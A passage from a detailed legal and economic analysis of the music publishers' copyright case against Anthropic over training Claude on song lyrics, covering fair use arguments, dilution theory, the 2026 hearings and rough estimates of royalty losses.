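The publishers are probably right that "American Pie" does little for Claude's coding. But a language model learns English from all its training text at once, and lyrics contain plenty of ordinary English, along with slang and rhyme. The publishers' argument is stronger if Judge Lee treats lyrics as a distinct use with a distinct purpose, while Anthropic's is stronger if she considers the training as a whole.

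The rule about widespread conduct is a good reply to Nash's remark because it concerns what Universal would lose if every AI company trained on lyrics without paying, rather than what it has lost so far. The publishers support their claim of predicted losses by pointing to AI songs on streaming platforms and in the charts, but they still have to connect that trend to training on lyrics.

The publishers' attempt to distinguish the two earlier rulings only partly succeeds. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* alleged no infringing output, whereas the publishers have a great deal of it. This difference helps the publishers on copies and adaptations but not on dilution, because Judge Alsup assumed there would be a flood of competing books and still held that the training was fair. Better market evidence distinguishes only *Kadrey*, and it helps the publishers only if Judge Lee accepts Judge Chhabria's view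 of the law.

### If Anthropic didn't need the lyrics

The argument about need comes from *Warhol*. Andy Warhol had made portraits of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and after Prince died, Warhol's foundation licensed one of them to a magazine publisher. The Supreme Court held that the first factor favoured Goldsmith because her photograph and the portrait had much the same purpose, to illustrate a magazine story about Prince, and the foundation had no other convincing reason for using her picture.

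A parodist has a reason to borrow from a particular song, since nobody can make fun of a song without using some of it. Someone who borrows "to avoid the drudgery in working up something fresh", in the words of *Campbell*, has a much weaker claim to fair use. The publishers place Anthropic in the second group. An Anthropic executive called works like theirs interchangeable, and the publishers argue from this that the company copied their lyrics because they were available.

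Anthropic answered that it needed the whole collection, which doesn't mean it needed any particular document in it. In a filing of 8 September quoted by MLex, it said, "What matters is having a large and diverse set of materials".

The best precedent for this is probably *Authors Guild v. Google*, since Google had no special interest in most of the books it scanned. But Google had to copy each book to make it searchable, whereas Anthropic says Claude would be almost exactly the same without these 499 songs.

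Anthropic could still argue that separating lyrics from the rest of the web would have been too difficult. Judge Lee seemed somewhat sympathetic to this in 2025, when she found that the proposed injunction gave Anthropic no clear way to tell which text to exclude. But the publishers say Anthropic already filtered its data for duplicates and offensive language. Skipping azlyrics.com and a few similar sites doesn't sound harder than that, although it would have left in the lyrics on fan pages and forums.

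Need is not always decisive, however, because *Warhol* treats a distinct purpose as a justification in itself. Another justification matters most when the copy and the original serve the same purpose. Admitting that it could have managed without the lyrics would therefore do little harm to Anthropic's defense if Judge Lee agrees with Judge Alsup that training is very different from entertaining listeners, but much more if she thinks part of the purpose was to produce lyrics.

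The admission strengthens Anthropic's position on dilution. Both issues depend on how much the lyrics contributed to Claude.

| Contribution of the lyrics | Justification for copying them | Dilution caused by copying them |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Weaker, because Anthropic could have left them out | Small, because Claude would write similar songs anyway |
| Large | Stronger, because the model needed them | Large, because the copying made the competing songs possible |

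The argument helps Anthropic on harm but hurts it on justification. The publishers' claim that Anthropic didn't need their lyrics helps them on justification, but it undercuts their claim that Anthropic copied the lyrics so that Claude could write substitutes. Parties may argue in the alternative, but Judge Lee or a jury will have to settle on one account of what the lyrics contributed to Claude.

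The publishers can hold both positions, because Anthropic may not have cared whether its data included lyrics, and Claude may still have learned to write songs from them. Kaplan's declaration is good evidence of what Anthropic wanted but much weaker evidence of what Claude learned. Anthropic's comparison with a human reader, who absorbs the "style" of lyrics, is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that the lyrics made no difference.

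The interchangeability of lyrics also helps Anthropic only against the dilution claim. When Claude recites "American Girl" to a user, it doesn't matter that Anthropic could have trained on another song. And if copyright entitles publishers to training fees, interchangeability affects only the size of those fees, just as a bakery that can buy flour from any mill gets a lower price but still has to pay.

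### When every song's contribution is marginal

Anthropic says that any individual item has a marginal effect on a model. This is almost certainly true of a single song, but it is equally true of every other song, book and article in the data, and Claude's ability to write comes from all of them together.

Lee and Tushnet describe the method that produced models like Claude as scaling, in which developers improve a model by increasing its training data, computing power and size exponentially. A simple invented example shows what this does to the argument. Suppose that a model's songwriting score rises by 10 points each time the number of lyrics in its training data increases tenfold:

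$$S(n) = 10\log_{10} n$$

A model trained on a million lyrics scores 60, and one trained on a hundred scores 20, so the extra lyrics are worth 40 points. Removing *k* lyrics from a total of *N*, where *k* is comparatively small, reduces the score by:

$$10\log_{10}\frac{N}{N-k} \approx 4.3\,\frac{k}{N}$$

The loss from removing 499 songs out of a million is about 0.002 points, which no listener would notice. If about 2,000 owners each held 499 of the million lyrics, the losses from removing each owner's songs alone would add up to about 4.3 points. So if every owner sued separately and the court looked only at that owner's songs, roughly nine-tenths of the 40-point improvement would not be attributed to any owner's work.

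The real curve may have a different shape, but whenever extra data brings diminishing returns, the owners' separate contributions will add up to less than the whole. A rule that looked only at each owner's contribution would therefore give a developer more protection as it copied more. A developer that copied every song ever written would owe nothing, even though one that copied only 500 might have to pay for them.

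Courts have dealt with small shares of a large practice before. In *Texaco*, the parties agreed to focus on one researcher, chosen at random from several hundred, and on eight articles found in his files. The journal's publishers can't have lost much on eight photocopies, but the court treated them as an example of Texaco's company-wide copying and found market harm. Under *Campbell*, courts also consider whether the conduct would harm the market if it became widespread.

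Anthropic's point therefore defeats the version of the dilution claim in which copying these 499 songs produced the competition. It is a weak answer to the broader version, in which the competition comes from AI companies generally training on lyrics without permission. But if Judge Lee considers training as a whole, she can also consider its benefits as a whole, including the code and drug research that the publishers want to exclude. The statute also still refers to the market for "the copyrighted work", so the publishers would have to show that widespread training on lyrics would reduce what the 499 songs earn, compared with training that left lyrics out.

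### Book and news publishers defend licensing

The outside groups supporting the music publishers are worried about more than songs. The Association of American Publishers' *Brief of Amici Curiae AAP, N/MA, STM, and Authors Guild* (2026) warns that a ruling for Anthropic could "eviscerate" the trade in text for AI. The four organisations that filed it represent book, news and academic publishers and more than 17,000 writers. They agree with the music publishers that AI systems displace the works they copy, but focus more on the market for licences.

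Their main evidence is a long chart of deals. It lists 19 partners for OpenAI alone, including the *Financial Times*, News Corp and Condé Nast, and also covers Google, Meta and Microsoft. The chart strengthens RIAA's evidence that developers of general-purpose chatbots pay for text. But the deals it lists for those developers mostly cover news, magazines and books, so it doesn't show that any of them paid for lyrics.

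The chart also mixes licences for training with licences that let an AI system look up documents while it answers a question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. A company that wants its chatbot to discuss today's news needs access to today's articles, which can't have been in last year's training data. Deals for that access are weak evidence of what anyone would pay to train on "White Christmas".

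The Association of American Publishers answers the charge of circular reasoning by saying it is "equally circular" to ignore a market because it is new. It points out that the market for training licences was less developed when the parties litigated *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. But the two judges rejected that market because copyright gives authors no right to control it, so additional licensing deals don't answer their objection.

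The two sides also disagree about whether licensing helps small developers. The Association says it does, by removing the threat of lawsuits. EFF thinks it would shut them out, and cites a study that found at least 64% of large language models published between 2019 and 2023 used data from Common Crawl, which is free. This worry, too, is stronger for a model trained on the whole web than for one trained on lyrics.

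### Whether the Constitution rules out dilution

Lee and Tushnet make the most ambitious argument against dilution, that it would be unconstitutional. Lee (2025) had already made this argument against the Copyright Office's version of the theory in *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*. According to the law firm Constantine Cannon, the technology groups Chamber of Progress and Engine make a similar claim in another brief and add that dilution conflicts with the text of the Copyright Act.

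The professors start with the clause that lets Congress grant copyrights, which covers authors' "respective Writings". A genre is not any author's writing, and they say, "No one can own entire genres". If a country song by Claude counts as harming the owner of another country song merely because both are country songs, copyright has in effect expanded to cover the genre.

The professors also rely on the First Amendment, arguing that a new song that copies nothing is protected speech even if its author used AI. They say that counting such songs as harm discriminates by content, because it depends on the song's genre, and by speaker, because it singles out people who use AI. They mention a song that Chief Justice John Roberts's son made with AI. As a fallback, they argue that courts should avoid readings of a statute that raise serious constitutional doubts, and they note that the word "dilution"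 doesn't appear in the Copyright Act.

RIAA answers that Lee focuses on users' speech and plays down the developer's copying. This objection has considerable merit. A ruling against Anthropic would require it to get permission to copy lyrics in training, but wouldn't ban anyone's song or make the song's author liable. Many laws that raise the cost of making a tool affect what people can say with it, and courts don't usually treat those laws as censorship.

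The professors' argument is stronger when they apply it to the reasoning in *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003). The Supreme Court held in that case that copyright rarely needs extra First Amendment scrutiny because it has built-in protections for speech, including fair use and the rule that ideas are free for everyone. If a court used the fourth factor to hold a developer liable for the effects of unprotected ideas, it would weaken both protections. This is a reason to read the fourth factor narrowly, though it doesn't prove that the dilution theory is unconstitutional.

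Judge Lee may not need to go that far. EFF and the professors both cite *Yonay v. Paramount Pictures* (2026), in which the heirs of a journalist whose article inspired the film *Top Gun* sued over its sequel and lost in the Ninth Circuit. According to the professors, the case confirms that anyone may use a work's unprotected elements, even if this affects the market for the original. The decision binds Judge Lee, but it concerned whether the sequel infringed the article at all. Paramount didn't need a fair use defense, whereas Anthropic admits that it copied the lyrics.

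CCIA's brief also cites *Loper Bright* (2024), which held that courts must interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to government agencies. The ruling makes it harder for the publishers to rely on the Copyright Office's report.

### The Betamax comparison

Anthropic's supporters repeatedly compare Claude to the video recorder. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios*, known as the Betamax case, film studios sued Sony because its customers were taping television programmes at home. EFF recalls the claim that the recorder was to film producers what the Boston Strangler was to a woman alone at home. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that taping a programme to watch later was fair use, and that Sony could sell the recorder because it had substantial lawful uses. CCIA points out that home video then became one of Hollywood's most lucrative sources of income.

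EFF draws the lesson from Sony that courts should not stretch copyright in response to frightening predictions about new technology. That is sensible advice, and the publishers' brief does rely on some frightening predictions, but the facts of Sony are not very close to those here. Anthropic copied the lyrics itself, whereas Sony didn't copy any films to build its recorder. The recorder also made no new programmes, so the Supreme Court did not have to consider whether a large number of them would count as harm. And the studios lost after a trial at which the judge heard their evidence of harm and found it speculative, which if anything is a precedent for holding a trial here.

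The history of copying machines is less one-sided than Anthropic's supporters suggest. CCIA cites *Williams & Wilkins v. United States* (1973), in which a court allowed government libraries to photocopy medical journals, and notes that publishing grew alongside the photocopier. Publishers then set up a system for licensing photocopies, and two decades later, in *Texaco*, a court counted the fees Texaco had avoided as market harm, though photocopying continued after that ruling.

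EFF also mentions that the composer John Philip Sousa attacked the player piano and the gramophone in 1906 as threats to his livelihood. Two years later, in *White-Smith v. Apollo*, the Supreme Court held that companies making player piano rolls did not infringe the copyright in the songs on them. Congress changed the law in 1909 so that once a song's owner had allowed one roll or record of it, anyone could make another for a royalty of two cents a copy. EFF could cite this history as proof that Congress should deal with new technology, while the publishers could use it to show that an industry can pay songwriters and still thrive, since player pianos went on selling well for more than a decade.

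## October to December 2026: the hearings and the figure of 120,000 requests

Judge Lee heard argument on both motions in San Jose on 21 October 2026, three months after the hearing date the publishers had originally put on their motion. The hearing lasted all day and ended without a ruling.

### The argument about demand on 21 October

Anthropic asked Lee to find that training Claude on song lyrics was fair use. Its lawyer, Sonal Mehta, called the training transformative and said it leads to new content, EconoTimes reported. Anthropic says that Claude learns how language works from lyrics and that this knowledge is useful in fields such as science and education. The company also argues that letting copyright owners block the technology would ignore the Supreme Court's view that copyright exists to benefit the public, according to The News International's *Anthropic faces its next fair use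 test over song lyrics* (2026).

Oppenheim, speaking for the publishers, said that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics over six months and argued that AI-generated material could crowd the market. Unlike the count of past requests, the crowding is a prediction.

Lee asked the publishers to explain how Claude's ability to write lyrics supports their claim that demand for their works is under threat. EconoTimes did not report their reply, or whether Oppenheim cited the figure of 120,000 requests as part of it.

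The question is hard because Claude could write excellent lyrics without costing the owner of "American Pie" any money. For that harm to occur, someone has to ask for lyrics and then use them where an existing song would otherwise have earned money. Oppenheim's figure of 120,000 requests is evidence that people ask Claude for lyrics.

The publishers gave their fullest answer in their March motion. Concord Music Group argued that Claude can produce lyrics in seconds and that a flood of AI music would "crowd out" emerging songwriters and discourage others from starting. This is a better argument that Claude threatens songwriting in general than that it threatens 499 existing songs.

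The motion also cites *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), in which a federal appeals court held that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. The publishers conclude that Claude's lyrics add nothing to the human creativity that copyright is meant to encourage. The motion doesn't explore the ruling's more practical effect on demand. If nobody owns a jingle by Claude, an advertiser can use it without owing a licence fee, which makes it a cheap alternative to a licensed song. But nobody could properly claim a lyricist's royalty on it either. A streaming service that enforced this would keep some royalty money in the pool for human writers, though it would struggle to tell who wrote a given verse.

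In EconoTimes' paraphrase, Mehta said the publishers had not pointed to any particular damage to their market from Claude "or another large language model". If she had mentioned only Claude, the publishers could have replied that, under *Campbell*, courts consider what would happen if everyone did the same. Her statement also covers Claude's direct competitors, but not music generators such as Suno, the subject of much of the evidence about AI songs.

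Lee had made a similar complaint when she refused the injunction in March 2025. But the publishers had to prove harm then, whereas Anthropic has to prove fair use.

### Whether mash-ups can be fair use

Lee appeared open to Anthropic's defence and said that "mash-up" lyrics produced by AI might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*.

The publishers use the same word in their motion. Concord Music Group complains of Claude's "mashups and mangled copies of lyrics", meaning answers that join words from existing songs to other text, and calls them unlicensed commercial remixes. Lee's remark makes more sense if she was also talking about answers that contain protected words. She could have meant something looser, such as a song that blends several writers' styles without taking any of their words, but such a song infringes nothing and so would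 need no fair use defence.

If so, it was bad news for the publishers, who treat such answers as plain infringement. But they have good precedents. In *Warhol*, the Supreme Court gave a commercial remix as an example of a use that does not become fair just by adding new expression. In *Dr. Seuss v. ComicMix*, a case about a mash-up, the Ninth Circuit rejected fair use partly because the book repackaged Dr. Seuss's work without commenting on it.

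ComicMix prepared one book that closely followed one author's work. A mash-up by Claude might take a single line from each of five songs, or turn a chorus into a joke about the singer. Fair use depends on details like these, so some of Claude's mash-ups could qualify and others might not. If Lee rules that some are fair use, the publishers will find it much harder to count the fees they would have charged for those as market harm, even though they do license remixes.

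### Splitting the case into parts

Law360 also reported that Lee questioned how to "slice and dice" the scope of the case. Under Rule 56, a judge can grant summary judgment on part of a claim or defence, so Lee could rule separately on different parts of Anthropic's conduct.

In their motion the publishers separate output from training, arguing that lyrics copied into Claude's answers have no fair use defence, whatever the purpose of the training. They quote testimony by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models shouldn't output copyrighted content because it is "against the law to do so". They also cite *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), in which the Supreme Court rejected a magazine's fair use defence for printing about 300 words from a manuscript of more than 200,000 words.

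Amodei's testimony is awkward for Anthropic, but it doesn't settle who makes the copy when a user asks for one. Anthropic's position, according to PayAuthors, is that the user does. Lee could accept the publishers' argument about copied lyrics and still find that the training was fair use, or leave that question to a jury.

She could also rule separately on outputs that copy lyrics and outputs that are new lyrics. Oppenheim's figure would then matter only to the ruling on new lyrics.

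### Where the figure of 120,000 comes from

EconoTimes attributed the number to Oppenheim and named no document behind it. Four things about the figure remain publicly unexplained:

- which six months it covers;
- whether it includes people who reached Claude through other companies' software;
- whether it is a count or an estimate;
- who decided that a request was for synthetic lyrics.

An explanation is most likely to be in the publishers' own filings and exhibits. PayAuthors reported that on 22 September 2026 the publishers refiled their March motion in a fuller public version and also publicly refiled their August brief.

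The figure most likely comes from the records Anthropic had to produce in 2025, which cover exactly six months, from 22 September 2023 to 22 March 2024. Two of the collections in the case are too small to contain 120,000 requests. Anthropic's search for the songs in the suit produced about 15,000 prompt-output pairs, and by May 2025 the publishers had handed over fewer than 5,000 from their own tests. The remaining candidate is the random sample of 5 million pairs.

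If the figure of 120,000 requests comes from the sample, it would cover only Claude.ai, and every request in it would have been more than two and a half years old by the time of the hearing. In that case, the publishers or their experts probably classified the requests, since the court ordered Anthropic to produce the records and left it free to dispute the publishers' classifications.

It would still be unclear whether Oppenheim meant a count of requests found in the sample or an estimate for all of Claude.ai, and the difference between the two is very large. Chen, Anthropic's data scientist, put the full dataset at hundreds of millions of records, so the table uses a range of 200 million to 999 million. It does not adjust for the uneven sampling of the weeks before and after the lawsuit began.

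| Meaning of 120,000 | Share of records | Implied total for the six months |
|---|---|---|
| A count within the sample | 2.4% | About 5 million to 24 million |
| An estimate for all of Claude.ai | 0.012% to 0.06% | 120,000 |

Chen's guess that the rate of lyric requests could be as low as 0.01% fits the estimate much better. Oppenheim also had a strong reason to tell the judge about "millions" of requests if his evidence had supported that figure.

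On the other hand, the publishers had alleged that "literally millions" of Claude records contained the term "lyric", which fits a count within the sample better. A rate of 2.4% means about 1 prompt in 42 asked for a song, which is not absurd for a chatbot that people were trying out for fun. A cautious lawyer might also prefer a raw count, because it leaves the other side's expert no extrapolation to attack.

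The word "nearly" also sounds more like a count than an estimate. An estimate based on 1,000 lyric requests in the sample would have a margin of error of about 6%, or roughly 7,000 requests either way. But lawyers round estimates too, so this is weak evidence.

All of this assumes that the two six-month periods are the same. Oppenheim may have used newer records, and the figure could then include other products and far more capable versions of Claude. The public accounts of the hearing don't support treating 120,000 as the total number of songs people asked Claude for.

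### The hearing on 30 October

Lee was much less patient at a hearing nine days later, on 30 October. She called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery", Law360 reported. She also described an "overarching concern" that she could not get clear answers about the categories of AI output at issue.

Law360's summary refers to the publishers' fight with Anthropic over song lyrics, which could describe either of their two suits. It almost certainly describes the first, because fair use was the central question in the motions Lee heard on 21 October, and her complaint about categories continues her earlier question about how to divide the case. In the second suit, Anthropic and Amodei had asked the court only to dismiss particular claims, according to PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026). One of those claims concerned Claude's output,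 so a little doubt remains.

The two hearings don't give a consistent sign of how the judge will rule. On 21 October she seemed receptive to fair use, even for some outputs that borrow from existing songs. On 30 October she was irritated with Anthropic, the side arguing for fair use. She may find a lawyer's answers evasive and still agree with the legal conclusion, but if she can't tell which outputs are in dispute, she will find it hard to rule that no material facts are disputed.

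### Why the fourth factor depends on the categories

Claude's copies compete with licensed lyrics, and its adaptations may cost the publishers a fee. A new song that borrows nothing counts as market harm only if a court accepts the theory of dilution, which holds that new works can harm the market for existing ones by competing with them, even without copying them.

Lee therefore can't weigh the harm until she knows roughly how many of Claude's answers are copies and how many are new songs. If most are copies, the fourth-factor analysis looks fairly traditional, but if nearly all are new songs, the publishers' case on output depends on a theory that no appeals court has adopted.

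Sorting the answers is harder than it sounds, and the publishers' own motion does it in two ways. Concord Music Group starts its account of the facts with what users typed, describing lyrics Claude gave in response to direct requests, then those it gave in response to other prompts, and finally "new" lyrics. Its market-harm argument sorts the answers by whether Claude returned a copy, a derivative or something new.

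Suppose a user asks Claude for a new song about a breakup, and two of the 20 lines it writes come from an existing hit. Based on the request, this is a synthetic lyric, even though it contains copied material. The publishers could use the same answer as evidence of two kinds of harm, by citing it as an example of infringement and by including it among the 120,000, since Oppenheim's figure, as reported, counts requests.

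The label for the last group is more of a problem. The heading in the motion's fact section refers to "new" lyrics "based on the Works". The Copyright Act uses almost the same words for derivative works, which only the owner may authorise. If Claude's new lyrics are derivative works, they infringe, and the publishers can object to them without relying on dilution. Otherwise, "based on" can only mean that Claude learned from the songs, as it did from the rest of its training data.

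Anthropic's position also changes with the category. It relies on the new content Claude produces to argue that training is transformative. When an answer contains existing lyrics, Anthropic says the user caused the copying. When an answer is new and might compete with a songwriter, the company says such competition isn't harm. These positions are compatible, but a judge who wants a single account of what Claude's output is for won't get one. That may be what Lee found slippery, though Law360 doesn't specify in its summary which arguments she had in mind.

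Better sorting would help both sides in some ways. Anthropic would benefit if a fair count found that copies were very rare. The publishers would benefit if it clearly showed that Claude's answers include many adaptations, because they could then claim a familiar kind of harm from requests that look harmless.

### The second suit and the ruling of 4 November

The publishers' second suit began as an attempt to expand the first. In August 2025 they asked Lee for permission to add claims that Anthropic had used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to download pirated copies. They said they had learned this from Judge Alsup's rulings in *Bartz*. Lee refused on 8 October 2025, according to PayAuthors' *Judge denies music publishers' request to add BitTorrent claims* (2026).

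The publishers filed a separate case on 28 January 2026, with Amodei and the Anthropic co-founder Benjamin Mann as additional defendants, Bloomberg Law reported. Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive* described it as a $3 billion suit over "brazen" mass infringement of sheet music and songbooks. The suit covers over 20,000 works, so the claim comes to about $150,000 each, the most the Copyright Act allows in statutory damages for wilful infringement. At the same rate, damages for the 499 songs in the first suit would be about $75 million. The larger risk to Anthropic in the first suit is the effect a loss would have on other cases.

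On 4 November 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed claims against Anthropic and Amodei in the second suit but let the publishers amend their complaint, Law360 reported. The ruling was probably only a limited victory for Anthropic. According to PayAuthors, Amodei had asked the court to dismiss the claim that he was directly liable for the BitTorrent downloads. Anthropic had challenged only the claims about Claude's output and about copyright management information, the details that identify a song's title, writer and owner. Neither motion challenged the claims that Anthropic itself had infringed by downloading the songs or training on them, so those claims survived unless the judge went further than the defendants had asked.

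The ruling does not directly affect the market-harm question, because the motions did not concern fair use. But it may make the publishers rely more on the first suit for an early decision about Claude's output.

The first suit also includes a claim about copyright management information. On 17 September 2026 Anthropic pointed Lee to *Doe v. GitHub*, in which the Ninth Circuit had just upheld the dismissal of similar claims about an AI coding model, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). A win for Anthropic on this claim would narrow the suit without changing the fair use question.

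### Other music suits that are waiting

Sony and Warner have also sued Anthropic. According to Fortune, they allege that it took lyrics from sites such as Musixmatch and LyricFind and trained Claude on them, and they seek up to $150,000 for each song the court finds it infringed. Musixmatch's user agreement forbids scraping. The allegation could strengthen a fourth-factor argument. These sites pay for lyrics, so if Anthropic took lyrics from them, it would be easier to compare what it did with what a licence would have cost.

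In October 2026 another music company accused Anthropic of pirating songs, training Claude on them and removing their copyright information, according to Law360's *Music Co. Accuses Anthropic Of Training Claude On Catalog*.

Lee's decision won't bind the judges in these cases, but it would be the first summary judgment ruling to apply the arguments from *Bartz* and *Kadrey* to song lyrics. It would also involve evidence of copied output, which neither of those cases had. The News International expects it to influence dozens of suits by authors, news outlets and visual artists as well. As of the latest reports, from November, she had not ruled on either side's motion.

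## What 120,000 requests can and cannot show

Asking Claude for a song doesn't in itself cost a songwriter anything. Before a request can reduce anyone's streaming royalties, several more things have to happen:

1. Claude writes a lyric that the user wants to keep.
2. Somebody sets it to music and releases the song.
3. People listen to it.
4. Their listening takes money from a human writer.
5. Claude could not have written the lyric as well without training on the publishers' songs.

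A request for a jingle can lead to harm in fewer steps, because an advertiser who takes the words from Claude may deprive a songwriter of a commission before anyone hears them. In either case, Oppenheim's figure counts only the requests. Chambers' legal guide *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) concluded from *Kadrey* that plaintiffs "must build market evidence", particularly of indirect substitution and dilution, and most of that evidence has to come from what happens after the request.

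### What people asked for

The number of requests can differ from the number of songs. A user who dislikes a chorus may ask for five new versions, each of which Anthropic stores as a separate prompt-output pair, while another may ask for ten songs in one message. EconoTimes reported only the number of requests, but if the figure comes from the 2025 sample, the parties can use its user codes to count the people who made them.

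What the users wanted matters more. A teacher who wants a rap about photosynthesis, for example, would never have hired a lyricist, and a man who wants a birthday song for his grandmother might at most have bought a card. A novelist who needs words for a fictional band is a more likely lost customer, since the publishers license lyrics for use in books. A songwriter stuck on the last line of a verse will earn royalties on the finished song, so Claude's help may even add to the supply of human music.

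Anthropic can argue that private, playful and professional requests like these make up most of the 120,000. That seems likely for a general-purpose chatbot, but press accounts of the hearing include no breakdown to confirm it.

Claude's lyrics also had to be good enough to use. If the requests date from September 2023 to March 2024, Claude 2 and closely related models answered most of them, because Anthropic didn't release Claude 3 until March 2024. Those models are now several generations old, so even if users threw away nearly all of the lyrics from them, people may well keep more of what Claude writes today.

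Casual readers can like the work of old models, too. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Porter and Machery asked 1,634 people to tell poems by ten well-known poets from imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. The participants were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. A second group, rating the poems without knowing which were which, tended to prefer the imitations. The researchers suspected that people who rarely read poetry like poems that are easy to understand. Most pop lyrics are easy to understand, so the result may carry over to songs, although listeners also respond to the tune and the singer.

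### From a lyric to a released song

To turn Claude's lyrics into a song, the user still has to compose and record the music or paste the lyrics into a generator such as Suno. Nobody has published data that trace lyrics from Claude to released songs. Similarly, in *AI music has become 'the Ozempic of the industry'*, the composer Jennifer Walshe (2026) noted Suno's vast output but thought it impossible to know who is using it.

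Comparing the requests with the number of AI tracks reaching one streaming service gives some sense of scale. Over 183 days, 120,000 requests come to about 660 a day. According to Music Business Worldwide, the publishers cited an estimate that Deezer was receiving more than 60,000 AI tracks a day by January 2026. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), a Deezer announcement, gives the number as nearly 90,000 a day by October.

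The table makes the unrealistic assumption that every request became one track. It first uses 120,000 as the total for Claude.ai, then roughly 5 million and 24 million, the totals implied if Oppenheim was counting within the court-ordered sample.

| Reading of the figure | Requests a day | Compared with 60,000 tracks | Compared with 90,000 tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests: 120,000 | 660 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
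| Count in the sample, low total: 5 million | 27,000 | 46% | 30% |
| Count in the sample, high total: 24 million | 131,000 | 2.2 times as many | 1.5 times as many |

If one request in 100 led to a release, that would mean about seven tracks a day on the smaller reading and between 270 and 1,300 on the larger one. Deezer receives so many tracks each day that seven would go unnoticed and even 1,300, though noticeable, would be under 2% of the total.

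These percentages illustrate size and do not estimate Claude's share of AI music. If the requests come from the court-ordered records, they are roughly two to three years older than the tracks. In addition, Deezer's detector is designed to recognise the output of music generators such as Suno and Udio, so it would presumably miss a song with lyrics by Claude if people composed and performed the music. It would also count a Suno track even if a person wrote all the lyrics.

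### How many people listen

AI songs make up more than half of the music delivered to Deezer on peak days but get only 1% to 3% of streams, according to Wendel. In 2025, up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent. Fraudsters typically upload tracks and use software to play them repeatedly, hoping to collect royalties. Deezer excludes the fraudulent streams it detects from its royalty payments.

Taking 85% off the 1% to 3% leaves 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. This estimate is rough, because it applies the highest fraud rate from 2025 to the share of streams in 2026, but it is close to Universal's figure. According to the site AI Musicpreneur, Nash, Universal's chief digital officer, told investors that AI music accounted for less than 0.5% of organic consumption, meaning listening by real people. The ten most popular AI acts of 2025 ranked between 7,049th and 92,141st in the world.

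The audience isn't clearly growing, either. Deliveries of AI tracks to Deezer rose by half between January and October 2026, but AI's estimated share of streams went from 3% to between 1% and 3%. Deliveries may also have levelled off, since they were already at about 90,000 a day in July, when PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket* reported that Deezer planned to delete AI tracks that were used for fraud or hadn't been played for at least six months.

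Deezer's numbers have two opposing biases. The company sells its detection technology to the rest of the music industry, so it benefits when people worry about AI music. It also keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, which must reduce how often people hear them. Playlists that swap a human song for an AI one, as in the publishers' example, should therefore be rare on Deezer, and AI songs may do better on services that recommend them.

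Many people seem to have saved AI songs without realising it. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reported that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October had at least one fully AI-generated track in playlists they brought from other services. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries, and 74% of the 6,672 who used music streaming thought they had none. The two groups are different, so the gap is only suggestive.

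The 57% sounds like a lot of AI music, but it may be very little. A large collection can easily contain one AI song even if such songs are rare. If each song has a probability *q* of being AI-generated, the chance that a collection of *n* songs contains at least one is:

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

About 57% of 1,000-song collections would contain at least one AI song even if *q*, the share of songs made by AI, were only 0.08%, or fewer than one in 1,000. This assumes that AI songs are spread evenly. If some people collect them, the average share could be higher.

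Listeners who can't recognise AI music may still object to it. In an earlier Ipsos survey for Deezer, in November 2025, 97% of people failed a blind test with two AI songs and one by humans. If passing meant labelling all three correctly, random guessers would have failed only 87.5% of the time, so some of the AI songs must have sounded convincingly human. Yet 41% of streaming users in the 2026 survey wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music. Sixty-one percent would listen to it at least once out of curiosity, down five points from a year earlier.

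People don't always act on what they tell pollsters. Before the end of 2026, Deezer plans to let users exclude AI music from search results, and the number who turn the filter on will be better evidence than poll answers of how many mind AI music.

The publishers reason that listeners who can't tell the difference might accept a substitute. But the blind test used whole songs, so it can't separate the effect of the lyrics from that of the voice and the tune.

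### What human writers lose

In streaming, the money that moves from other songs to those with lyrics by Claude is roughly:

$$\text{royalty} = R \times k \times r \times s \times p$$

*R* is the number of requests, *k* the share that produce a lyric the user keeps, *r* the share of those lyrics released as songs, *s* the average number of genuine streams per song, and *p* the songwriting royalty per stream. The formula assumes a fixed royalty pool. Oppenheim's figure relates only to *R*, so every other value in the table is invented.

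| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 120,000 | 24 million |
| Requests that produce a lyric the user keeps | 25% | 50% |
| Kept lyrics that become released songs | 1% | 10% |
| Released songs | 300 | 1.2 million |
| Genuine streams per song | 100 | 1,000 |
| Songwriting royalty per 1,000 streams | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| Royalty that moves | $18 | $720,000 |

The high estimate is 40,000 times the low one. Uncertainty about what Oppenheim's figure means accounts for a factor of 200, and guesses about what users did with the lyrics account for another factor of 200. Even if we knew exactly what the 120,000 counted, the estimates would still differ by a factor of 200 because of those guesses.

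The loss is spread across all other songs. If the 499 songs in the suit received one in every 1,000 streams, their owners would lose about $720 in the high case and two cents in the low case.

Lost commissions could cost writers far more. If one request in 1,000 came from a business that would otherwise have paid a songwriter $500, the loss would be $60,000 in the low case and $12 million in the high one. But a lost commission doesn't harm an existing song, so this larger loss is harder to fit into the publishers' legal argument.

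There is good evidence that generative AI has displaced other kinds of paid writing. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, in *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), studied more than a million job posts on a large freelancing website from July 2021 to July 2023. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT, posts for writing and coding jobs that AI could automate fell by 21% compared with posts for jobs that depend on manual skills. This comparison helps rule out a general slump in freelancing as the cause. It is reasonable to guess that buyers of cheap jingles behave like buyers of cheap advertising copy, but the study didn't measure songwriting, and it counted job posts, not writers' total income.

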